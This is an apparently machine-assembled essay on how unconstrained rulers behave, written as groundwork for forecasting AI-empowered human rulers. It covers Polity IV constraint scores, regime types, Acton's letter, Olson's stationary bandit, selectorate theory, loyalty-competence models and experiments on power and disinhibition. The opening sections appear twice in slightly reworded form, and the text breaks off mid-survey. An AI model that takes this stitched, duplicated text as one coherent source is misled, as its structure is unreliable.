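# How Unconstrained Rulers Behave, and What It Says About Concentrated Power

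## What rulers' conduct can tell us about concentrated power

An unconstrained ruler is one whom no legislature, court, party, army or electorate can reliably block or remove. Emperors, kings, generals and party chiefs have come close to that position for most of recorded history, and dictators still governed about a third of the world's countries in 2010, according to *The Politics of Dictatorship* (Frantz and Ezrow, 2011). Historians, political scientists, economists and psychologists have studied how such rulers behave and why.

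Advanced AI gives us a new reason to study how rulers behave. Every ruler so far has needed other people, such as soldiers to obey orders, officials to run the government and workers to tax. The summary of *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group might seize a state, says that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power." If AI systems did that work instead, one person or a few could rule without human support, as an "AI-empowered ruler". Nobody has observed such a ruler, so any forecast of how one would treat everybody else has to start from earlier rulers.

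Forecasts of how unconstrained rulers would behave differ widely. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, as an example of what unchecked power allows. It also describes a more hopeful argument, that autocrats repress people partly to stay in power, so a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to do it. 80,000 Hours does not find this argument compelling. Choosing between these forecasts requires some view of why rulers behave badly.

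### Degrees of constraint

Political scientists have tried to score how constrained rulers are. The best-known scale, in the Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users' Manual*, grades countries each year from 1 to 7 on executive constraints, the limits on what a head of government can decide alone. At 7, a legislature, ruling party or council has at least as much power as the executive, as in most parliamentary systems. At 5, the executive is stronger than any such body, but the body often defeats the executive's proposals or sometimes refuses it money. At 3, there are a few real limits, such as a legislature that blocks some decrees or an independent judiciary. At 1, the ruler has "unlimited authority". Signs of this include ignoring the constitution, ruling repeatedly by decree, and appointing and dismissing at will the members of any body that might object.

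Even a ruler who scores 1, and so faces no legal obstacle, has to worry about being overthrown or killed. The scale leaves out coups and assassinations, which the manual calls irregular limitations. This omission matters because, as Frantz and Ezrow stress, insiders bring down dictators far more often than popular uprisings do. Members of Argentina's junta overthrew their own leader, Roberto Viola, in 1981 because he had opened talks with union leaders and brought civilians into the cabinet. Nigerian officers removed Yakubu Gowon in 1975 because they found him indecisive and he had stopped consulting them.

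The scores also depend on judgement. The Center for Systemic Peace, which maintains the Polity data, scores the United States executive at 1 from 20 January 2025, but still codes the country as choosing its executive in competitive elections. Someone who gave more weight to the American courts and Congress would have given a different score.

A second approach is to classify autocracies by who holds power. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, did this for 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010, based on who controlled policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. In a personalist regime, such as Libya under Qaddafi, one person controls these, and the party and army are too weak to restrain that person. In a party regime, a ruling party controls them and can at times overrule its leader. In a military regime, the officers rule as a body, and the general at the top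 answers to the others. If that general escapes his colleagues' control, the regime counts as personalist. Monarchies, where a royal family rules, form a separate class. Any regime in which a party, officer corps or similar body limits the leader can be called an institutionalized autocracy.

In practice, these types differ in whether the people around the ruler can act together. Party bosses and senior officers belong to an organisation that existed before the ruler's favour and might outlast it, and officers also command troops. Personalist rulers pick the people around them, often relatives and friends, who compete with one another for the ruler's attention. Frantz and Ezrow expect such rulers to be the hardest for their own supporters to unseat. Personalist regimes became steadily more common after 1946, and by 2010 they rivalled party regimes as the most common kind of autocracy.

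### Acton's letter

The most famous sentence on the subject, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely," comes from a private letter of 5 April 1887 in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. Lord Acton, a Catholic and a Liberal, was writing to his fellow historian Mandell Creighton, an Anglican priest who was working on a history of the papacy. Acton had reviewed Creighton's latest volumes and thought they treated the medieval popes far too leniently over the Inquisition. He also objected to Creighton's general rule that historians should judge people in high office with some indulgence. Acton wrote that any presumption should run against the holders of power, and should grow as their power grew.

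Acton's dictum that power tends to corrupt was advice to historians on how to judge dead rulers. No court could try a pope, so he argued that historians should judge popes severely. He supported this advice with examples, including a report that Elizabeth I had asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots. He did not compare rulers with anyone else, so the dictum is not an empirical finding.

Acton's next sentence gets less attention and makes a separate claim. He wrote that "great men are almost always bad men," even when they have only influence and no authority, and that authority makes matters worse. So he held two theories, one about the kind of people who rise to power and one about how holding power changes them.

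Creighton's reply, four days later, was closer to a third view. He agreed that the morality of men in power is almost always lower than that of most people, but the popes he studied seemed to him men like himself, "sorely tempted by the possession of power" and constrained by the institution they represented. Herbert Butterfield, a later historian who distrusted moral verdicts on the past, remarked in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931) that Acton's dictum might excuse a historical figure as easily as condemn one, since it is harder to be indignant with a particular pope if power would have corrupted anybody.

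### Four meanings of "power corrupts"

People who repeat Acton's line may mean any of four things, which I will call selection, corruption, disclosure and incentive.

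## What rulers' conduct can tell us about concentrated power

An unconstrained ruler is one whom no legislature, court, party, army or electorate can reliably block or remove. Emperors, kings, generals and party chiefs have come close to that position for much of recorded history. *The Politics of Dictatorship* (Frantz and Ezrow, 2011) reports that dictators still governed about a third of the world's countries in 2010. Historians, political scientists, economists and psychologists have studied how such people behave and why.

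Every ruler so far has needed soldiers to obey orders, officials to run the government, and workers to produce something worth taxing. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group might seize a state, notes that today "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power". If AI systems did these people's work instead, one person or a small group could rule without human support, as an AI-empowered ruler. Nobody has observed such a ruler, so a forecast of how one would treat everybody else has to start from earlier rulers.

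Forecasts of how rulers with unchecked power would behave differ widely. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers advisers at 80,000 Hours, cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, as an example of what such power allows. It also sets out a more hopeful argument, which 80,000 Hours does not find compelling: autocrats repress people partly to stay in power, so a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to repress them. Choosing between these forecasts requires some view of why rulers behave badly.

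### Degrees of constraint

Political scientists have tried to score executive constraints, the limits on what a head of government can decide alone. The Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users' Manual* describes a widely used scale from 1 to 7, part of a dataset that grades countries' political institutions year by year. At 7, a legislature, ruling party or council has at least as much power as the executive, as in most parliamentary systems. At 5, the executive is stronger than any such body, but the body often defeats its proposals or sometimes refuses it money. At 3, the limits are real but few, such as a legislature that blocks some decrees or an independent judiciary. At 1, the ruler has "unlimited authority", and signs of this include ignoring the constitution, ruling repeatedly by decree, and dismissing at will the members of any body that might object.

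Even a ruler who scores 1 and faces no legal obstacles has to worry about coups and assassinations. The scale leaves out these threats, which the manual calls irregular limitations. The omission matters because insiders bring down dictators far more often than popular uprisings do, as Frantz and Ezrow stress. Members of Argentina's junta overthrew their own leader, Roberto Viola, in 1981 because he had opened talks with union leaders and brought civilians into the cabinet. Nigerian officers removed Yakubu Gowon in 1975 because they found him indecisive and he had stopped consulting them.

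The scores also rest on judgement. The Center for Systemic Peace, which maintains the Polity data, scores the United States executive at 1 from 20 January 2025, but still codes the country's executive elections as competitive. Someone who gave more weight to the courts and Congress would have chosen a different score.

Autocracies can also be classified by who holds power within them. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, sorted 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010 by who controlled policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. In a personalist regime, such as Libya under Qaddafi, one person controls all three, and the party and army are too weak to restrain that person. In a party regime, a ruling party holds those powers and can sometimes overrule its leader. In a military regime, the officers rule as a body, and the general at the top answers to the others.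 If he escapes their control, the regime counts as personalist. Monarchies, where a royal family is in charge, form a separate class. Any regime in which a party, officer corps or similar body limits the leader can be called an institutionalized autocracy.

How easily supporters can unseat a ruler depends largely on whether they can act together. Party bosses and senior officers belong to organisations that exist independently of the ruler, and officers also command troops. Personalist rulers pick the people around them, often relatives and friends, who compete with one another for favour. Frantz and Ezrow therefore expect personalist rulers to be the hardest for their own supporters to unseat. Personalist regimes became steadily more common after 1946, and by 2010 they rivalled party regimes as the most common kind of autocracy.

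### Acton's letter

The most famous sentence on the subject, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely," comes from a private dispute about popes in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* of 1887. Lord Acton was a Catholic historian and a Liberal, and Mandell Creighton was an Anglican priest writing a history of the papacy. Acton had reviewed two of Creighton's volumes and thought they let the medieval popes off far too lightly for the Inquisition. He also objected to Creighton's general rule that historians should judge people in high office with some indulgence. In his letter of 5 April, Acton wrote the sentence just after arguing that any presumption should run against the holders of power, and grow as their power grew.

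Acton's dictum that power tends to corrupt was advice to historians on how to judge the dead. He argued that because no court could try a pope, historians had to judge popes severely. He gave examples, including a report that Elizabeth I had asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots. But he did not compare rulers with anyone else, so the dictum is not an empirical finding.

After writing that power tends to corrupt, Acton made a separate claim that gets less attention. He wrote that "great men are almost always bad men," even when they have only influence and no authority, and that authority makes them worse. So he held two theories, one about the kind of people who rise and one about what office does to them.

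Creighton replied four days later with something closer to a third. He agreed that the morality of men in power is almost always lower than that of most people. But the popes he studied seemed to him men like himself, "sorely tempted by the possession of power" and constrained by the institution they represented. Herbert Butterfield, a later historian who distrusted moral verdicts on the past, remarked in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931) that the dictum might excuse a historical figure as much as condemn one. It is harder to be indignant with a corrupt pope if power would have corrupted anybody in his place.

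### Four meanings of "power corrupts"

People who repeat Acton's line may mean any of four things: selection, corruption, disclosure or incentive.

Different routes to power tend to favour different kinds of people, which is called a selection effect. A route that requires betrayal and violence presumably favours people who are good at both. 80,000 Hours relies on this effect when it argues that someone willing to seize power probably has other bad traits too.

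A corruption effect is a change for the worse in someone's conduct or character, caused by holding power. This is the plain meaning of Acton's words, but it is hard to distinguish from selection in any one life. Theodor Schaarschmidt, a psychologist and journalist, gives the example of Recep Tayyip Erdogan in Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* (2017). Erdogan sold sesame bread on the Istanbul waterfront as a teenager, became mayor by 40, and became known abroad as a reformer who abolished the death penalty. Later his government jailed journalists, prosecutors and generals. His biography fits the view that power changed him, but it also fits the view that he was ruthless all along and that this helped him rise.

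The idea of disclosure comes from the biographer Robert Caro, who wrote that "power reveals". In a passage on Lyndon Johnson, reprinted in Nieman Reports' *The Pulitzer Centennial* (2016), Caro wrote that someone who is climbing has to hide whatever might make others refuse to help, and no longer needs to once at the top. Johnson often showed brutality in his Senate years, but the Los Angeles Times' *Book review* (2012) of a later volume recounts that as president he showed a commitment to civil rights and to ending poverty. When an adviser warned him against spending power on lost causes, Johnson answered, "Well, what the hell's the presidency for?" Disclosure can therefore reveal good traits as well as bad ones. Unlike selection, it doesn't depend on a filter on who rises. It requires only that people behave differently while they need support than they would like to.

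On the incentive reading, a ruler's character hardly matters, because the position rewards bad acts and most people who held it would commit them. Personalist rulers may be hard to oust, but Geddes and colleagues find that 69% of those who are ousted face exile, prison or death, compared with 37% in party regimes. An ordinary person facing those odds might arrest a rival now rather than wait.

### One purge, explained four ways

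A hypothetical president, Tarn, wins office in a party vote, governs mildly for eight years, and in the ninth has forty senior officers shot for plotting against him, though the evidence of a plot is thin. If AI systems then took over the army's work and nobody could threaten Tarn again, what would he do next?

If the purge came from incentives, it will end, because there are no officers left to fear. But Tarn's mildness may have come from incentives too. He may have paid pensions and built schools because he needed people's support, which he no longer needs. 80,000 Hours argues that a permanently secure ruler has no rational motive to torture dissidents, but also none to keep looking after anyone whose interests become inconvenient. Such a ruler could still do harm out of spite or fanaticism.

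If power corrupted Tarn over eight years of obedience and praise, the shooting was a stage in a decline, and we would expect his tenth year to be worse than his ninth. A decent successor would be safe to be around at first and dangerous later. The effect of total security would depend on which part of holding power does the damage. If it is deference, security should make rulers worse, but if it is fear of rivals, security might help, and at least one writer holds that it would improve people.

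If selection explains Tarn's conduct, we should expect little change in him. He was always willing to kill people who stood in his way, and he still is, though fewer people now oppose him. The explanation is more useful for predicting how other rulers will behave. If control of powerful AI goes to whoever wins a ruthless contest, the winner will probably resemble Tarn. His record is a poor guide to how someone would behave who took control reluctantly or happened to be in charge when the technology arrived.

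On the disclosure account, a ruler's past conduct is a weaker guide to his future conduct than on any other account. Tarn's eight mild years show how he behaved while he needed supporters, and even the purge shows only how he behaved while he had something to fear. We don't know what he would do if he had no need of supporters and nothing to fear, and Tarn may not know either. Across many such rulers, we should expect wide variation, with some turning out much kinder than their careers suggested and some much worse.

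Several of these explanations could be true together. A contest for power might favour callous people, office might make them more callous, and danger might give them occasion to act on it. The practical question is how much each contributes, and a single biography is not enough to determine that.

### Comparisons, samples and new conditions

Butterfield's remarks on Napoleon show why it is hard to tell how much of a ruler's conduct comes from his power. Napoleon had no government over him, no police to restrain him and no fear of social disapproval, but Butterfield wrote that we do not know whether the Prussian king, or we ourselves, would have been more moderate with the same power. To learn what the power contributed, we would have to compare Napoleon with similar people who never had it, or with many different people who did. Counts of misdeeds need a comparison too. If 40 of 100 unconstrained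 rulers ordered a purge, we could judge the effect of their power only by counting purges among constrained rulers who faced similar wars, poverty and plots.

Famous tyrants make the problem worse because writers choose them for their fame. Writers cite Pol Pot, the Khmer Rouge leader, because so many Cambodians died under his rule, but few people can name the autocrats who governed with equal freedom and did nothing memorable. A list drawn from memory can show that unchecked rulers are capable of atrocity, but not how often they commit one. Geddes and colleagues faced a similar problem after the Arab uprisings of 2011, when another scholar proposed using the fall of communism in 1989–1991 to forecast the outcome. They preferred to use nearly every autocratic breakdown since 1946 rather than a small and unusual group. In that fuller record, fewer than a quarter of leadership changes in autocracies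 led to democracy.

Even with a complete list, the way regimes are classified can bias a comparison. Geddes and colleagues' coders distinguish a military strongman from a general who answers to his colleagues partly by whether he has had other officers killed or jailed. Tarn's purge would therefore count towards classifying his regime as "personalist". If a study then found that personalist rulers purge more officers, that result would partly follow from the definition. Comparisons that use outcomes outside the coding rules, such as economic growth or famine, are less prone to this problem.

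Even a sound finding about past rulers might not hold under new conditions. Historically, great personal power has usually come with great personal danger. The 69% figure is for the rulers whom parties and armies restrain least. If they behave badly, the cause could be the power, the danger or both, and an AI-empowered ruler might have the power without the danger. The essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person) concludes that the effect "must be predicted from psychology, since nothing much like it has occurred yet".

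No ruler has been perfectly secure, but history is still useful because some rulers have been much more secure than others. In Geddes and colleagues' comparison, about 5% of monarchs lost office each year, compared with 16% to 20% of military rulers. Researchers can check whether conduct improves as the danger falls. Extending such a trend to a ruler who faces no danger is still a guess, and its reliability depends on what produced the trend. Findings that rest on incentives may reverse, because incentives change when the ruler's position changes. Findings about the kind of person who wins power should carry over better, because replacing the army with machines does not in itself change a ruler's character, but this assumes that the same kind of contest decides who controls the machines.

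## What theory predicts when no one can check a ruler

Economists and political scientists have developed the incentive explanation in more detail than the other three. They assume a ruler has a simple goal, usually money or staying in power, and work out how that ruler would behave. They can then change one condition, such as where the ruler's income comes from, and see how the predicted behavior changes. But the predictions depend on the assumed goal, and real rulers may want other things.

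### Roving and stationary bandits

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson starts with the case of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Warlords like Feng taxed people heavily and kept much of the money for themselves. Yet most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed. Olson wanted to explain why people would prefer a thief who stayed to one who moved on.

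Olson argued that a roving bandit takes everything, because anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect this produce very little. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more by taking only part of what people produce, since they then have a reason to keep producing. He also gains from preventing murders, because the people who would have been killed pay taxes, and from providing public goods such as order and roads, which make people more productive. Olson called this stake in people's output an encompassing interest, and compared the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

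Such a ruler still takes as much as he can. Suppose a country would produce 100 units a year without taxes, and output falls by one unit for each percentage point of tax because people work and invest less. At a tax rate t, output is 100(1−t) and the ruler collects 100t(1−t). A 20% tax brings him 16 units, and so does an 80% tax, because output falls to 20. He collects the most at 50%, where output is 50 and he takes 25.

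At that rate the ruler gets half of any increase in output. A canal that costs 10 and adds 30 to output brings him 15, so he builds it. A canal that costs 10 and adds 15 would also benefit the country, but it would bring him only 7.5, so he doesn't build it. He keeps spending on public goods until the last unit spent raises output by 1/t, which here is 2. Azfar and McGuire (2001) derive the general rule in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, for a ruler who maximizes his tax revenue minus his spending on public goods. A benevolent government that could raise money without discouraging work would keep spending until the last unit raised output by only 1.

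*Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (McGuire, 2015) shows that heavy taxes can shrink the economy so much that a selfish ruler invests more than a benevolent one would, to make up part of the loss.

Ruling groups may behave better than a single ruler if their members also earn a living in the economy. Suppose a group earns half of all market income. At tax rate t, it receives the tax revenue, 100t(1−t), plus half of what people keep after tax, 50(1−t)². The total, 50(1−t²), is highest when t is zero, so any tax the group levied to enrich itself would cost it more in lost earnings than it brought in. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, call such a group's interest "super-encompassing" and prove that the group would tax only to pay for public goods, redistributing nothing to itself.

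The group has to be large for this to work. In the same example, a group that earned a quarter of market income would set a tax of 33%, and one that earned 1% would set a tax of 49.5%. So rule by a small group would be almost as costly to everyone else as rule by one person.

The group must also pay the same tax rate as everyone else. If it could exempt itself and tax only the other half of the economy, it would tax them at 50%, keep its own 50 units and collect another 12.5. Azfar and McGuire mention a real-world worry of this kind, that ethnic majorities in some developing countries use the state to extract money from minorities.

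One proposed remedy is to let the minority's region elect a government with its own power to tax and spend. Azfar and McGuire prove that in their model this government would choose to do nothing. If the ruler already takes 50%, an extra local tax of one percentage point would cost residents one unit of income, partly in tax and partly in lost output. The tax would raise half a unit for public goods, and those goods would add only half a unit to residents' income.

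### Objections to the bandit model

In Skaperdas's model in *Proprietary Public Finance* (2011), subjects gain nothing when a ruler ends banditry, whereas Olson thought they gained enormously when a bandit settled down. Under anarchy, half the population are bandits, and the rest spend half their time guarding what they produce. A hundred people produce 25 units in total, and each ends up with a quarter of a unit. Then a ruler hires guards and eliminates banditry. Output rises to 40, but the ruler takes all of the extra 15, and everyone else still has a quarter of a unit.

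If the ruler is better than the bandits at seizing goods, producers can end up worse off than under anarchy, with about 40% less in one version. If several rulers compete for territory, they eventually spend all the gains from better protection on fighting each other.

Skaperdas gets a different result because his ruler takes whatever producers can't keep from him by force, while Olson's ruler sets a tax rate and sticks to it. How much producers keep in Skaperdas's model depends on how well they can resist, so a ruler with much better means of coercion would leave them with less.

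Another objection is that many dictators do not act to maximize revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) makes this point about Stalin and Mao. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) adds Hitler, and argues that the dictators with the most power led their countries into humanitarian disasters, contrary to Olson's theory.

The cases of three notorious tyrants show that an encompassing interest is not a reliable safeguard, though they can't show that Olson was wrong about the typical autocrat. Stalin's arms spending is consistent with Olson's theory, because Olson expected rulers to spend their surplus on military power, prestige and conquest. The killing of millions of subjects is much harder to explain, because the ruler lives off their work.

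Olson conceded that pure self-interest was a "caricature" of human motives. He used it partly so that democracy would not look better merely because he had assumed its leaders were nicer. This assumption is reasonable for comparing political systems, but less so for predicting what one ruler will do.

### How long the ruler expects to last

The argument for stationary bandits requires a ruler who expects to stay in power long enough to collect future taxes. Suppose he can seize a merchant's warehouse, worth 100, or leave it alone and collect 10 a year in tax, starting next year. If he has an 80% chance of surviving each year, he can expect 8 next year, 6.4 the year after, and so on, for a total of 40, so he seizes the warehouse. If his yearly chance is 95%, the same tax is worth 190 to him, so he leaves the warehouse alone. The break-even point is about 91%.

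Going by Geddes and colleagues' figures for how often rulers lose office, the average monarch would leave the warehouse alone, while the average military ruler would seize it. Olson argued that a ruler who has no reason to care about future output becomes a roving bandit again, even if he stays in one place. Such a ruler will also repudiate his debts and print money.

But a secure ruler can still be impatient. A ruler who is certain to rule forever might value each year's income at only 90% of the previous year's. He would then value the warehouse's future taxes at 90, so he would take the 100 now.

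Even a patient ruler has trouble convincing his subjects that their property is safe. He can promise never to seize anything, but he can overrule any judge. His subjects also don't know who will succeed him. They therefore invest less than they would under a government that courts could hold to its word. Olson thought hereditary succession might help by giving the king a reason to care about the country after his death and making a struggle over the throne less likely. Historical records offer some tests of this. Stephen Haber objected early on that many long-lived autocrats expropriated heavily, as Easterly (2011) reports in *Benevolent Autocrats*.

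Skaperdas notes that McGuire and Olson's formal model does not include time, so the claim about horizons rests on Olson's informal argument. An earlier model by Grossman and Noh does include the length of a reign, but lets the ruler's conduct affect it. In that model, a ruler who taxes too much and provides too little is more likely to face a successful revolt.

Insecurity can make a ruler behave worse or better, depending on what causes it. A general who will probably fall whatever he does has little reason not to loot the treasury, while a king who will fall only if he loots it has a reason to hold back. If both became perfectly safe, the general would have more reason to protect the economy, but the king would lose one of his reasons for restraint.

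### Paying the people who keep a ruler in power

The king in McGuire's 2015 model keeps power indefinitely without spending anything, but real rulers have had to pay soldiers, officials and allies. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in 2003, is about how they pay. It assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office, and that to do so they must satisfy a winning coalition, the people whose support they need.

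Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend on keeping this coalition loyal. He could give its members cash, or he could build a water system worth $1,000 to every resident of the country. If the coalition has 100 members, cash gives each of them $1 million, so he pays cash. If it has a million members, cash gives each of them only $100, so he builds the water system. Everyone outside the coalition gets clean water too, although he doesn't need their support. He switches to the water system when the coalition passes 100,000 people.

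The "selectorate" is the larger pool of people who could join the coalition. If a ruler needs 100 supporters and can choose them from a party of a million, each supporter is easy to replace and has a lot to lose if the ruler falls. They will therefore stay loyal for smaller rewards, and the ruler can keep more for himself.

In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) use the theory as one reason to expect less investment in health, education and technology under personalist rule. Coalitions may also differ in their ability to remove a bad leader. Besley and Kudamatsu, whose work Easterly describes, argue that autocracies perform best when the people who choose the leader can remove him without losing their own positions.

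The survey *Public Good Provision by Dictatorships* concludes that dictatorships provide considerably fewer public goods than similar democracies, though not all studies agree. Both Olson's theory and selectorate theory predict this, and the survey notes that researchers have mostly measured the gap rather than tested one explanation against the other. The two theories differ most for a ruler who needs no supporters but still lives on taxes. Olson's theory predicts that he would build the canal that adds 30 to output, because it pays for itself. Under selectorate theory, he has no coalition to please, so he would need some other reason to build it.

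### Fear, loyalty and bad advice

Rulers can also do great harm by mistake. In Ronald Wintrobe's "dictator's dilemma", as Blattman and colleagues summarize it, people who fear punishment censor themselves, which deprives a dictator of information he needs to survive. A ruler who frightens people into obedience can't easily tell who supports him. Egorov and Sonin give the example of the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceausescu, who called a mass meeting in December 1989 to demonstrate his support. Video of the meeting shows his surprise when the crowd turned out to be angry.

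A free press could have warned him, but it would also have told ordinary Romanians how many others were angry, making it easier for them to act together. A dictator can use secret police instead, but then he has to share power and money with them. Egorov and Sonin argue that some rulers can do without this information. Oil-rich dictators allow less press freedom than oil-poor ones, who need the press to keep their bureaucrats working properly.

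Competent advisers present a similar problem. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models a ruler who relies on a minister to judge how serious a plot is. A competent minister saves him from wasting money guarding against harmless plots, but can also tell when a plot is likely to succeed and is therefore worth joining.

A later survey by the same authors contains a simplified version that we can put numbers on. Suppose half of all plots are weak and certain to fail, and the rest will succeed if the minister joins them. A minister who joins a weak plot suffers a punishment worth 100. An incompetent minister can't tell the plots apart, so he faces even odds and will betray the ruler only for a bribe above 100. A competent minister recognizes 90% of weak plots. When a plot looks strong to him, it is strong about 91% of the time, so a bribe of just over 10 is enough.

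The ruler can't fix this by threatening a harsher punishment for successful traitors, since he won't be there to carry it out. Egorov and Sonin find that weak and vulnerable rulers are especially likely to give up competence for loyalty. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, models another reason that could produce the same choice, which is what subordinates could do elsewhere. A capable minister may expect a good job under the next ruler, and so have less reason to protect this one.

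In a later model, Egorov and Sonin show how repression and bad decisions can reinforce each other. Repression reduces the threat to a ruler but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore cares even more about loyalty, so he appoints worse advisers and makes worse decisions.

These models assume only that the ruler wants to survive, so they can explain disastrous policies without assuming that he is greedy or cruel. They are not precise forecasting tools. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a co-author of the viziers paper calls its model a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for exact estimates. There is some evidence for the trade-off. Egorov and Sonin's survey cites Bai and Zhou's study of China's Cultural Revolution, which found that the purges replaced the most competent members of the elite with mediocre people.

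### A ruler who needs nothing from subjects

Suppose AI systems give a ruler an income of 10,000 units a year and protect him from every threat. The extra income alone would not change Olson's result. A ruler who always wanted more money would still collect his 25 units in tax and build the canal. His selfish reason to serve his subjects would disappear only if 25 units became too little to bother with, or if machines did his subjects' work so cheaply that they had nothing left for him to tax.

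Some of the ruler's reasons to treat his subjects well might turn into reasons to treat them badly. If a farm pays him 10 a year in tax, but his machines could earn 30 a year from the same land, he gains by taking the land. A long time horizon strengthens this incentive, because he expects to collect the extra 20 for many years. Subjects who produce little may still occupy land and use energy that he wants.

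Selectorate theory leads to a similar conclusion. A ruler with no coalition to satisfy does not have to buy off generals or build a water system, so he can do whatever he likes with the $100 million.

But he would also lose several reasons to harm people. Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Economy Lectures 13 and 14*, lists three reasons why a ruling elite might tax the middle class: to raise revenue, to influence the prices of inputs such as labour, and to consolidate its power. An elite that owns farms or factories may want other employers to hire less, so that wages stay low. It may also want to keep the middle class too poor to challenge it. These motives would be weak for a ruler who did not need his subjects' money or labour and could not lose power.

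He would also have less reason to censor the press or purge able ministers. If his AI advisers were competent and could not betray him, he would not have to choose between good advice and safety. He might still make terrible decisions for other reasons.

That leaves the ruler's own preferences, and even weak ones could matter a great deal. If keeping every subject in comfort cost 50 units a year, a ruler with an income of 10,000 and a little goodwill might well pay it, but one with a little malice could just as easily spend that much on harming them. We can't learn from these models whether goodwill or malice is more likely, because each starts with an assumption about what the ruler wants.

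## Experiments on what power does to behaviour

Psychologists can give people some power and watch what they do with it, rather than assume what powerful people want. In *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis (2014) define power as the ability to impose your will on people who can't do the same to you. Most of these experiments assign power at random, so the people who get it should be no more ruthless to begin with than the people who don't. Any difference in behaviour then comes from the power, or from something else the experimenters changed along with it.

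### Supervisors and prison guards

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 business students to supervise workers in a simulated task. Half of the students could raise or cut pay and transfer workers. The others could only persuade. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) recounts that the supervisors with formal powers usually used them, relying on persuasion in only 32 of 198 attempts to influence a worker. They also thought less of their workers. When asked if they would like to meet a worker for coffee, 35% said yes, compared with 79% of the supervisors without powers.

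The low opinion that supervisors with formal powers had of their workers is a more interesting result than their use of those powers, because it isn't corrupt to use a power that your job gives you. Supervisors without formal powers were almost three times as likely to think that workers tried hard because they wanted to, while those with powers tended to credit outside causes such as pay. A boss who believes that people work only because he controls their wages has less reason to respect them, and using that control may strengthen his belief.

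But the coffee result is a difference between about 5 of 14 students and 11 of 14. MacLellan could find no published replication after four decades and ran a small pilot of his own, in which supervisors with formal powers used them in only one of 16 attempts. The pilot is too small to overturn Kipnis's result, which itself came from too few students to settle the matter.

The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is much more famous but weaker evidence. Philip Zimbardo assigned 24 male students to be guards or prisoners in a university basement, and stopped after six days because the guards had become abusive. He concluded that ordinary people given too much power can turn into tyrants. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* objects that a few young men can't represent the range of human personality. Thibault Le Texier made a more damaging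 criticism in 2019. He searched the experiment's archives, interviewed participants, and found that the experimenters had given the guards precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners. The guards' cruelty may therefore show how people follow instructions, and it is poor evidence of what they would have chosen to do with power.

### Power as a loss of inhibition

Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published the most influential theory in this field, the approach-inhibition theory, in 2003. They argued that powerful people have more access to rewards and less to fear from others, so they pay more attention to what they might gain, feel better, and act on their impulses. In this theory, powerless people watch for threats and hold back.

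Scientific American describes a well-known experiment in which Keltner's team put people in groups of three and picked one at random to rate the other two. When the researchers brought in a plate of five cookies, the raters were far more likely than the others to take the last one, and they ate with their mouths open and scattered crumbs.

*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey, pooled earlier results from 813 samples with 269,534 participants and found the theory well supported. Power was associated with boldness more strongly than powerlessness was with caution, and people's emotions accounted for most of the link. These associations could also arise if cheerful, bold people find it easier to gain power.

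If power does make people bolder, it could encourage good behaviour as well as bad. Sabey's review links power to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment, but also to helping others and speaking up, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026). Sabey compares power to caffeine, which "enhances or ignites what would normally be there".

### Remembering power

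Many experiments in this field use priming instead of giving participants actual power. In this simpler method, which Adam Galinsky and his colleagues popularized in 2003, people write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. In the first demonstration, with 66 participants, an annoying fan blew in people's faces as they worked. About two thirds of those who had written about having power moved the fan, compared with fewer than a third of the others.

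Galinsky's group then used priming to test whether power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view. They asked participants to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. People primed with power more often drew the E so that it looked right to themselves but backwards to everyone else.

This finding has not held up well. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the forehead test in person and online. One American sample leaned in the predicted direction, but the others did not. The overall odds ratio was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 would mean no effect. Ebersole and colleagues (2016) also tried to repeat the group's work on perspective-taking and failed, according to *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* in FORRT's replication catalogue. The original study found a large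 effect of 0.77 standard deviations, while the new estimate, from almost 3,000 participants, was 0.03.

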